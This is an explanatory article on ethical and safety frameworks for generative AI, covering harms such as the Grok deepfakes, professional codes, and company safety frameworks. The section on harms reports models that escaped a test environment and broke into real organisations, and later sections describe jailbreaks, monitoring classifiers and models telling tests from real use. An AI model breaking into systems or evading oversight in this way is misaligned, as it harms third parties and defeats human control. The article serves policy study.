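# Ethical and safety frameworks for generative AI, and whether voluntary commitments can replace law

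## Generative AI and the kinds of ethical framework

Ethical and safety frameworks for generative AI are sets of rules on how people may build, test, release or use computer systems that produce text, images, audio, video, code or actions in response to instructions. They range from one-page statements of values to statutes enforced by fines. Since about 2017, researchers, company staff, legislators and campaigners have argued over how binding these rules should be, and above all whether AI companies' promises can replace law.

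### The technology and who builds it

A generative AI system is built on a model, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. The developer first adjusts the weights so that the model learns the patterns in a huge body of text, images or other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. After testing, the developer either runs the model on its own servers, where it can add filters or withdraw the model, or publishes the weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, notes that nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a model kept on the developer's servers. Rules about release therefore matter most for models whose weights will be published.

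Frontier models are the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. The frontier is hard to define in a rule. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines it by capability alone, with no threshold for computing power. That definition will not go out of date, but a company cannot always tell from it whether a given model counts. Some laws, including California's SB 53, use computing power and revenue instead. A company can check both figures, but a frontier model trained with less computing power may fall below the threshold.

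### The harms that frameworks address

Sexual deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people, are the best-counted case. Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and it complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images to the 4.6 million that Grok generated in that period (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative estimate of 1.8 million sexualized images of women, while the center's total also includes men and children.

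People also lost privacy in the episode. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* notes that the raw material was ordinary photos that people had posted online for other reasons.

False information from generative AI had reached the courts by June 2023, when a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. Developers have since reduced the rate of such errors, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is still too high for many high-stakes uses. Bias is harder to detect from a single answer. For example, the report notes that systems perform worse in languages that are rare in their training data, so people who use those languages get worse answers.

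The evidence on weapons is less direct. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It remains uncertain how far the difficulty of getting materials would still stop those novices. The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a competition in which an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It also reports that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

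Generative AI systems can also act outside human control. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three more break-ins, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). The tests required a model to find secret information hidden in another network. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the tests, the models could in fact reach the internet, and they treated real organisations as part of the exercise. Older models continued even after gathering evidence that they were on the open internet, while the newest one stopped. None of the three victims had noticed the break-ins. Anthropic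 saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. If the company's reading of its own records is right, the human set-up failed at least as badly as the models did. The case is awkward for anyone drafting rules because the harm came from safety testing, which nearly every framework demands.

### From principles to statutes

The term "ethical framework" has a narrower and a wider sense. *AI Needs a Strong Code of Ethics* (Green, Skeet and Tighe, 2023) uses "framework" in the narrower sense, for a third option besides legislation and a moratorium, in which companies do not create dangerous products in the first place. It describes a five-stage method for turning a value into a task. For example, a company that has committed to fairness examines its usage data for signs that some people have less access to its products. In the wider sense, an ethical framework is any stated set of rules on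 generative AI, whatever its legal force, including a statute. The wider sense is better for comparison because the same sentence can appear in a company handbook and in a law, with quite different binding force.

The kinds of framework can be ranked roughly by how much outside authority backs them. A statement of principles has the least, since it is a list of values that anyone can publish. A professional code is addressed to the individual members of an association, such as the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals. A company policy governs one firm. Among frontier developers, the main type of company policy is the safety framework, which describes how the company will find and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was an early example, and 12 companies published or updated such a document in 2025. Next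 is a pledge to a government, such as the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. It is a public promise with no legal penalty of its own. Under co-regulation, the next kind, companies write the detailed rules and a public authority enforces them. A statute has the most authority and sets the duties itself. Co-regulation and statute overlap in practice, because SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act both leave much of the detail to documents that companies write or help to write.

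### Four questions about a promise

How tightly any of these frameworks binds depends on how specific it is, who checks compliance, what follows a breach, and who may change it. The promise "we test models before release", for example, does not specify which models to test, for which dangers, how hard the testers must try, or what result would stop the release. A company could keep that promise by running tests for one afternoon and releasing the model whatever the results. Even thorough testing provides limited assurance, because performance in tests does not reliably predict what happens in use, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

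To check whether a rule is being followed, outsiders must at least be able to read it, which is not guaranteed in the United States. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to President Trump by AI policy advocates in September 2026, asked the administration to publish the voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models. Outsiders also need to know when something has gone wrong, but fewer than 30% of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses.

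The consequences of a breach range from embarrassment to fines. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called the White House Accord of September 2026 "morally binding", which is a reasonably accurate description of a voluntary pact. A rule that a company can amend by itself may guard against carelessness, but it offers little protection if the company changes its mind.

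Here is what typically becomes of the testing promise at each step:

| Form | The promise | Who checks | After a breach | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of principles | AI systems should be safe | Nobody in particular | Criticism | Whoever issued it |
| Professional code | Members evaluate systems thoroughly, risks included | The association, if someone complains | At most, loss of membership | The association |
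| Company policy | The company tests for listed dangerous capabilities | The company, or testers it picks | Bad press, unhappy staff | The company |
| Pledge to a government | Companies try to make their models misbehave ("red-teaming"), with inside and outside testers | Nobody, unless the pledge names a checker | Bad press, official displeasure | The signers and the government of the day |
| Co-regulation | Companies assess their own risks, within duties set by law | Auditors and a public authority | Fines | The company for the detail, the legislature for the duty |
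| Statute | Companies test as the law requires and keep records | A regulator | Fines, limits on sale | The legislature |

The ACM's professional code has a gap that better wording cannot fix, because nobody needs to join the ACM or hold a licence to train a model. Voluntary pledges are usually weakest on monitoring. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) observes that nobody set up a way to monitor the 2023 commitments or to tell the public how companies were carrying them out.

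A framework with more legal force does not always constrain companies more, as X's handling of the chatbot Grok shows. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, very large platforms such as X must identify and reduce the risks that their services create, every year and before they add functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Under this form of co-regulation, each platform writes its own assessment, and the European Commission can impose fines. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok as a risk, although X had built the chatbot into the network. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have covered Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. If so, X broke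 an existing duty, and the problem was how much freedom the company had to decide what the duty applied to. The Commission was still investigating in early December 2026, the week in which an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that adding provisions is better than enforcing existing ones.

### The 2019 survey of ethics guidelines

Statements of principle, the least binding kind of framework, were the first to become common. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gathered 84 documents that set out principles or guidelines for ethical AI, 88% of them published after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

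The three researchers sorted the contents under eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Solidarity came last with 6. No principle appeared in all of them. The counts measure shared vocabulary more than shared commitments, although people have often cited the top five as a consensus. The researchers had to group everything from removing bias in data to a right to appeal against a decision under "justice".

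Jobin and colleagues found that the documents differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, which issues and actors they covered, and how to put them into practice. Transparency could mean publishing source code, disclosing how a system uses data, or acknowledging its limitations. Data protection offices and nonprofits tended to propose audits, while companies mostly proposed technical fixes. The parties named as responsible for an AI system's decisions included developers, designers, "institutions" and "industry". Some principles also conflict. Larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, but collecting them is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data.

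It was also unclear who should enforce any of this. Critics already suspected companies of publishing ethics guidelines to avoid regulation, a practice now known as ethics washing. A larger review of 116 documents for the Council of Europe (2020) found much the same pattern of agreement on generic principles and sharp disagreement over what to do in practice. Both reviews predate ChatGPT and describe a debate about AI in general, in which people worried more about biased decisions than about models breaking into other people's networks.

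### Chronology

The later entries do not show a steady shift from voluntary commitments towards law. The trade publication MeriTalk noted that the New Delhi Declaration of 2026, which stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", had moved far from the safety focus of the first AI summit in 2023.

- **2017:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes its AI principles.
- **2018:** Google and the software company SAP issue AI principles, and the ACM revises its code of ethics.
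- **July 2023:** Seven companies make the first White House commitments.
- **September 2023:** Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- **November 2023:** The first AI summit, in Britain, produces the Bletchley Declaration, with 28 signatories.
- **May 2024:** Companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
- **August 2024:** The EU's AI Act enters into force, with duties that phase in over several years.
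- **September 2025:** California enacts SB 53.
- **February 2026:** The New Delhi summit issues its declaration.
- **September 2026:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term that here means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, point out.

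## The case that researchers should bind themselves

Safety policies, pledges and statutes mostly address companies, but another argument for ethical rules starts with the researchers who build the models. They learn of the dangers first, their work is one cause of the harm, and few other people could do it, so their refusal would have an effect. Laws also come late. Researchers should therefore accept binding rules now, without waiting for legislation.

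### The four premises

The premise about knowledge is the easiest to defend. A researcher who tests an unreleased model sees the results before any customer or regulator, and outsiders may never see them. Joe Benton, who had led a safety team at Anthropic, pointed out that the public learned that OpenAI models had broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face only because the AI agents had reached the open internet. *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练*, an article by Liu (刘, 2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports his remark. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma compares AI systems to medicines, which patients cannot judge by looking at them. Specialists can miss faults too. Sharma (2025), in *AI’s Hippocratic Oath*, cites a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia accurately but treated asthma as protective, because asthma patients in the data had been treated sooner and died less often. The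 researchers noticed only because they had built the model to be somewhat transparent.

Researchers who are well placed to notice a problem may still not look for it, or may not admit what they find. Anthropic found its three break-ins only when it went back over old test runs. Yoshua Bengio helped pioneer deep learning, the technique behind today's generative models. In an open letter to other researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he admits that he minimised colleagues' warnings for a long time, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could go on with work he loved.

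Bengio also accepts the premise about causation and writes that his research helped bring about the present danger. Most researchers contribute much less. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, observes that large teams build these systems, that no single member fully understands the result, and that people can rarely trace a problem to one person or action. That makes it hard to decide whom to punish, but it is a weaker reason to think that nobody has a duty, since a person can do wrong by joining in something harmful without being its only cause. Sharma gives the example of Covid-19, for which developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools in 2020, some within four weeks. Later studies found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested the tools and concluded that none was ready for real patients, though hospitals were already using them.

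Researchers have leverage only where their skills are scarce, which is at the frontier. The founder of Clearview AI, whose face-recognition service police have searched nearly a million times, had no real talent for AI engineering. Sharma recounts that the founder worked out how to build it from free code and research papers. A walkout by the world's best researchers would not have stopped him. Frontier researchers may also lose their leverage. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that frontier companies are racing to build systems that can improve themselves. If the companies succeed, they will need these researchers less.

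Another argument for self-regulation is that law is slow. At a dinner in early 2023, which Parr describes in *An A.I. Code of Ethics*, the Stanford philosopher Rob Reich urged the AI industry to adopt its own code quickly. His precedent was American film ratings, which worked because cinema owners refused to show unrated films. The diners also discussed gene editing, where a scientist who breaks the field's norms can lose funding and standing. Parr thought self-regulation would come much faster than legislation, but had only questions about enforcement, such as whether cloud companies would refuse to host an offender. Reich also expected a code to ward off harsher regulation. Critics of ethics washing complain of this effect, and Mittelstadt shares their worry. Voluntary codes may be part of the reason legislation has been slow.

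Even if all four premises hold, a conscientious person could test, warn and refuse without signing anything, so the case for binding oneself needs further reasons. One is that people reason badly about work they love, as Bengio's confession illustrates, and a rule they adopt beforehand is harder to argue away. Another is that ethics staff take on considerable personal risk when they raise problems, as Sharma notes, and a rule that colleagues share would spread that risk.

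Bengio goes beyond a code. In his letter of October 2026, he grants that there are real reasons to stay at a frontier company, including better information and more resources, but he tells researchers who put safety first that it is time to leave. He rejects the claim that America must get to self-improving AI before China, and each company's claim that it must get there before its rivals. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic a month earlier. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his resignation statement, in which he said of Anthropic and OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly". Bengio's letter is also a recruitment appeal, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that builds AI and wants to hire researchers who leave, but that does not make him wrong about the companies.

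### Codes, conference reviews and staged release

For people who stay, the nearest thing to a professional rulebook is the code of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society that adopted its own version of the ACM's code in January 2019. The AAAI code requires AI professionals to put the public good first, avoid harm, be honest about a system's limits, evaluate risks thoroughly and report signs of danger. AAAI wants the code to guide everyone who works with AI, but it can discipline only its members. Its Executive Council, or a committee the council appoints, may review a complaint, and the penalties include suspension and expulsion.

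The ACM has a longer list of remedies. Under its 2022 procedures, a chair rules on each complaint in consultation with the chief executive. The mildest remedy is a letter of admonishment. Others include counselling, community service, a bar on attending conferences, a ban on publishing with the ACM, and expulsion. An academic might well fear the publishing ban more than expulsion, but an engineer at a frontier developer might not care about either. Communications of the ACM reports that some people think the ACM should disclose more about the violations it finds. They have a point, because other people have to hear about a penalty to be deterred by it.

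Conferences can influence researchers who belong to no association, because researchers want to publish there. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to include a statement on the wider effects of their work, including harmful ones. It replaced the statement with a checklist the following year. Reviewers can refer a worrying paper to ethics reviewers, who advise the organisers, and the organisers can reject it. At its own venues, the ACM can punish a proven breach of its publication policies by retracting the article, refusing future submissions or writing to the author's employer. The policies also bind non-members, because authors agree to them when they publish. But conference review comes after the researchers have done the work, and a company that releases a model without submitting a paper avoids it.

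In a staged release, the developer publishes a weaker version of the model first, watches what people do with it, and holds back stronger versions while it studies the risks. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator, releasing four sizes between February and November. No professional body can sanction a developer that skips the stages. Sharma points out that Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download days before it promised the White House to develop AI responsibly.

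### A failed safety test under the AAAI code

Suppose a week before release, a researcher at a frontier developer finds that a model gives usable help with a cyberattack in a test where it should have refused. The managers listen to the researcher's concerns but still release the model.

Up to that point the AAAI code is fairly clear. Clause 2.5 calls for "extraordinary care" over risks in machine learning systems, and the researcher must report to the "appropriate parties" any issue that might lead to major risk. But under the same clause, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, the developer must either reassess them frequently while people use the system or not deploy it, so the managers can respond by promising to monitor the model. Clause 2.9 is no firmer, since not building the system "may be" the best option where harm is predictable.

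Once the managers have declined to act, it "may be necessary" under clause 1.2 for the researcher to blow the whistle. The researcher must first assess the situation carefully, because a misguided report can also do harm. The word "may" leaves the decision to a single researcher, who is probably frightened.

Under clause 1.7, unpublished test results are confidential. The researcher may disclose them only if they are evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code, and then only to "appropriate authorities". On a plain reading, that rules out a journalist. Whether the researcher may disclose a failed test therefore depends largely on how the company has worded its safety framework. If the framework forbids release after a failed test, the managers have broken an internal rule and the exception applies. If it lets managers accept the risk in writing, the researcher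 has to show a breach of the code itself. Clause 3.4 might support that claim, since it condemns leaders who set up processes that negligently violate the code's principles.

The researcher can also refuse further work on the model, because clause 2.6 makes a professional's ethical judgement the final guide to whether to work on an assignment. Under clause 2.3, someone who decides to break a confidentiality rule they think is unethical should consider challenging it through existing channels first, and must accept responsibility for the consequences.

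AAAI has not specified which authority should receive the report, and it cannot delay the release or protect the researcher from dismissal or a lawsuit. Under clause 4.2 of the code, the researcher can report the managers to AAAI, which can expel them if they are members, but by then the model will probably be in use.

### A handbook for the managers

Green and colleagues try to change what the managers do. Their 2023 essay draws on several years of listening to Silicon Valley executives. They believe the values executives profess, such as safety, fairness and privacy, already match what the public wants, and the industry lacks only agreement on how to build products that reflect those values.

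The handbook behind the essay spells out the five-stage method, which Flahaux, Green and Skeet (2023), in *An Overview of the Five Stages of the ITEC Roadmap*, summarise:

1. The board and senior executives decide whether to commit. If they do, they adopt a founding principle, "Our actions are for the common good of humanity and the environment", and appoint a Technology Ethics Champion.
2. The champion assesses current practice, which may involve surveys and interviews. An outside body can make the answers anonymous if staff are afraid to be honest.
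3. The champion defines a governance framework covering leadership, decisions, training and product design.
4. The head of human resources takes charge of changing the culture, and the head of product development takes charge of changing how teams design and run products.
5. The champion monitors the results, with annual assessments.

In such a company, the researcher with the failed test would at least have a senior person to go to. But everyone in charge of a stage works for the company, and the overview does not give the champion a veto over a launch. The head of product development, who is supposed to build ethics into the product, may also be the manager who wants to ship it. Flahaux and colleagues acknowledge that half-hearted efforts can anger staff and customers, but they think making no effort is worse.

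### Oaths and licences

An oath would give researchers a loyalty outside the firm, though by itself it carries no penalty. In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say*, the surgeon Dana Suskind (2025) recalls that she thought of an oath for AI engineers after watching her son promise to do no harm at a medical school ceremony.

Sharma would allow only licensed engineers to build commercial AI products. To get a licence, they would have to train and show that they were competent. They would then have to follow mandatory technical and ethical standards, which engineers would help write and enforce, and anyone who fell below a minimum standard of care could lose their livelihood. Sharma told Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*, that members of such a profession could dissent from an order without having to resign. A self-governing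 association would investigate misconduct and protect its members, whereas the researcher in the example has neither an association's protection nor the freedom to dissent without resigning.

The policy adviser David Evan Harris mentioned the proposal at a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*. In *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that he was not sure licensing was feasible. A commenter on the post gave a plausible reason for doubt. Doctors and lawyers work in public view all over the country, where peers in each state can keep an eye on them, while AI designers cluster in a few places and may hardly ever meet the people their work affects.

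Licensing also needs some agreement on what counts as malpractice. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, argues that courts should for now apply strict liability to AI, under which a victim need not prove carelessness. In the longer term, Choi argues, they should favour a professional malpractice standard for questions that experts cannot settle and that call for judgement. If Choi is right, courts are some way from adopting the standard that Sharma relies on.

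A more basic difficulty is that a licence has force only if a law forbids unlicensed work, so the most demanding form of self-binding depends on the legislation it was meant to replace. Sharma also does not expect a licensing law to create a profession immediately. She told Gosier that engineers would need ways to meet, share information and build skills together, as members of other professions once did.

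### Is AI development enough like medicine?

Oaths, licences and many AI principles borrow from medicine, but Mittelstadt argues that the comparison fails in four ways. First, a doctor's main duty is to the patient, while developers have no equivalent, and the company, its customers and the people a system is used to judge may all want different things. Second, doctors have a long tradition of debate about what a good doctor does, whereas AI developers come from many disciplines and share no such tradition. Third, medical ethics committees and professional boards have had generations of practice in applying principles to particular cases, but developers have no proven method for turning "fairness" into a design requirement. Finally, a doctor can lose the right to practise, while someone expelled from the ACM can keep working as a developer.

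Elizabeth Seger has replied that developers need principles as a starting point for building the practices that Mittelstadt finds missing. According to the Prindle Institute's *High Theory and Ethical AI*, she argues that principles give developers a shared vocabulary for weighing risks and help establish norms. Mittelstadt claims only that principles are not enough, and Seger's reply doesn't refute that, though it is a good answer to anyone who thinks they are useless.

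Medicine's own history may be a better reply, because medicine once lacked much of what AI lacks now. According to Mittelstadt, the American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, covered only professional conduct. Doctors and legislators wrote the modern rules on research after atrocities and abuses such as the Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee syphilis study. In 2019, Mittelstadt found no comparable turning point for AI, and it is too early to say whether the break-ins of 2026 will be one.

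He was also writing about AI of every kind, from criminal sentencing to insurance. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they test for many of the same dangers, so they should find it easier to agree on what counts as a failed test than on what counts as fair. It is harder to find an equivalent of the patient, whose interests a doctor is expected to put first. A frontier developer's staff answer to an employer with investors, and no code of ethics has changed that.

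Mittelstadt is open to licensing and suggests starting with developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. Sharma attributes the problem to engineers who do not know how to build better systems or have orders not to, but Mittelstadt warns that a focus on unethical individuals draws attention away from unethical organisations and business models. He seems to be right about this, since an engineer under orders mainly reflects on the employer. But his objection is about whether codes work, and a researcher who knows of a danger can have a duty to report it even if no code has ever made anyone else do so.

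### "Someone else will do it"

A researcher might accept all four premises and still see no point in refusing the work, because someone else would do it. Refusing changes almost nothing if the replacement is equally skilled, and it makes things worse if the replacement is less careful.

In a well-known example from 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who badly needs work and hears of a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he turns the job down, it will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. If only outcomes matter, he should take the job. Williams thought this reasoning missed something, because each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do.

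Coxon encountered the same reasoning at Anthropic. He says in Liu's article that staff there understood the risks but believed they had to build the technology themselves because others would not act responsibly. Coxon calls this an arrogant gamble. The argument is also suspicious because every company can use it about every other, and they cannot all be the most careful.

How replaceable a researcher is depends on the job. Someone who can train a frontier model is hard to replace, and even a few months' delay may be worthwhile. Delay is not always possible, though. In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy. For safety researchers, being hard to replace is a reason to stay, because leaving creates a gap. Bengio answers that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes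 conflicts with releasing the next model. Benton moved from Anthropic's safety team to METR, an independent body that evaluates AI companies' systems, so he still uses his skills for safety. Whether that is a net gain depends on how much access the companies give METR.

The objection also holds only if the replacement is free to take the job. A rule that bound everyone with the right skills would leave nobody to take it, which is probably the best reason to prefer a common rule to private conscience. But the rule would have to cover nearly everyone. Sharma told Gosier that she does not expect the United States to slow down unless rival countries agree to do the same, because comparably powerful models are coming out of China. An American profession could not discipline the people who build those models, however strict it was with its own members.

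## The case for safety frameworks written by companies

A company can set one rule for everyone it employs and apply it to every model it trains, whereas a professional code binds only the people who join the profession. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, lists twelve developers with published safety frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and the South Korean internet company Naver. These frameworks center on if-then commitments, in which the company promises that if a model proves capable of something dangerous, it will have stated safeguards in place before going further.

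Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, when language models could do little more than chat. By February 2026 they could browse the web, run code and operate a computer. That month, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had wanted rules for risks that did not exist yet but might arrive quickly. A conditional promise suits such risks because people who disagree about when, or whether, a model will be able to help make a weapon can still agree on what the company should do if it happens. Such a promise is also easy to make, because most of the burden comes only if a model reaches that capability.

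### How an if-then commitment works

The company starts by naming a threat and a plausible route from the model to the harm. With biological weapons, the worry is that a model could guide someone of modest skill through steps they couldn't otherwise complete. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for the threats it tracks most closely. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be plausible, measurable, out of reach with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Grok's fake nudes would fall well short of that standard, and so would most bias and false information. A company can therefore comply fully with its safety framework and still do a great deal of everyday harm.

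The company then sets a capability threshold, the point at which a model could make the threat real. A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold for biology if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means beyond the help the novice could have got from the tools of 2021. No single test score can show whether a model has crossed the threshold, because the threshold concerns what people could do with the model.

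OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that its framework covers, and keeps "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or probing by human experts, for cases that need more evidence. Its biological tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. The testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it, and OpenAI treats even that result as a lower bound. Because a model can improve between rounds of tests, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds", which should give warning before a model reaches the actual threshold.

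The company decides in advance which safeguards each threshold requires. Some safeguards limit what users can get out of the model. Others protect the weights from theft, since a thief could remove the model's refusals. At some thresholds the company must also guard against the model's own behaviour. For instance, OpenAI requires protection against misaligned actions (harmful actions that nobody asked for) before its staff make large-scale use of a model that could automate serious cyberattacks.

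Finally, someone has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and the evidence for the safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Employees may ask for a summary of the results and the recommendation, and may report suspected breaches internally. These options would help the researcher with the failed test, but perhaps not much, because if leadership overrules the group and declares the risk small enough, it is hard to say that anyone has broken the rule.

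### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the basic set, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for more capable models. The ASL-3 rules on release mainly addressed the risk that people with fairly modest resources and expertise could obtain chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

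The levels had force because Anthropic promised to pause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, that Anthropic promised to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. A footnote allowed an exception. In the 2023 version, it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, extended the exception to any case in which another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

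Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy, which also contains its October 2024 plan for ASL-3. The plan for preventing misuse had four layers:

1. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards. Anthropic may adjust them for partners such as safety testers, after checking how trustworthy the partner is and what the work is for.
2. Classifiers, which are separate machine-learning models, read each prompt and each answer in real time. The one that reads answers updates its score while the model is still writing.
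3. A slower system looks at conversations afterwards. A small, cheap model scans them and passes anything suspicious to a more capable one.
4. Staff look for new jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model past its safeguards, then patch the weakness and retrain the classifiers.

Anthropic planned to protect its model weights by requiring more than one person to approve access and by making that access temporary. It also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders and to sweep its offices for surveillance devices.

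Anthropic turned on ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. It has since specifically named its classifiers on prompts and answers as something it developed to comply, and Williams and Freund list classifiers, access controls and security controls among the protections in force. The main parts of the plan seem to have taken effect.

But Anthropic also narrowed the security standard that month. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the revision minor, and such people may well be impossible for any company to stop. Even so, a standard is less reassuring when the company that must meet it can narrow it just before the deadline.

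### The frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI published version 2 of its framework in April 2025 and promised a further revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). Google published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. Meta announced the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 2026).

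| | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 | Meta, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that speeds up AI research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI that speeds up AI research; models that undermine human control | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks, including mass scams; loss of control |
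| Thresholds | High (safeguards before release) and Critical (safeguards during development too) | Tracked Capability Levels for significant harm, Critical Capability Levels for severe harm | Moderate or lower, high, and critical, according to how far the model would contribute to a catastrophe |
| Who decides | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | "The appropriate governance function", which Google does not name | The Chief AI Officer, supported by a Director of Alignment and Risk |
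| Outside review | If OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available | Outside experts "as needed" | Outside experts "where appropriate" |

The companies worry about much the same risks but set different thresholds. All three consider what happens when AI begins to do AI research. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google's lowest Critical level for this risk requires that AI progress has sped up substantially compared with historical rates, so a model could easily meet OpenAI's definition without meeting Google's. Meta bases its loss-of-control category on people losing the ability to evaluate a model before release and to monitor it afterwards.

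All three companies have also kept some discretion. At its critical level, Meta has to protect the weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards. It must announce the change, remain stricter than the other developer and judge that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully. When Google weighs the risk of misuse, it may consider what similar models already on the market can do.

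Outside review is optional in each case, so much depends on who decides. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded AI companies, recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The index also finds it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Meta at least names an officer whom people can hold responsible, but the head of a company's AI work presumably wants its models released. A head of product development has the same conflict of interest under the handbook by Flahaux and colleagues.

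OpenAI first had to apply its highest threshold, Critical, on August 7, 2026, when it concluded that Astra, a model in development, might have reached that level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), experts then tested the model against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks, including one that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It trained Astra to refuse more reliably, added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and at first let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. On September 1, OpenAI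 declared the safeguards sufficient for release.

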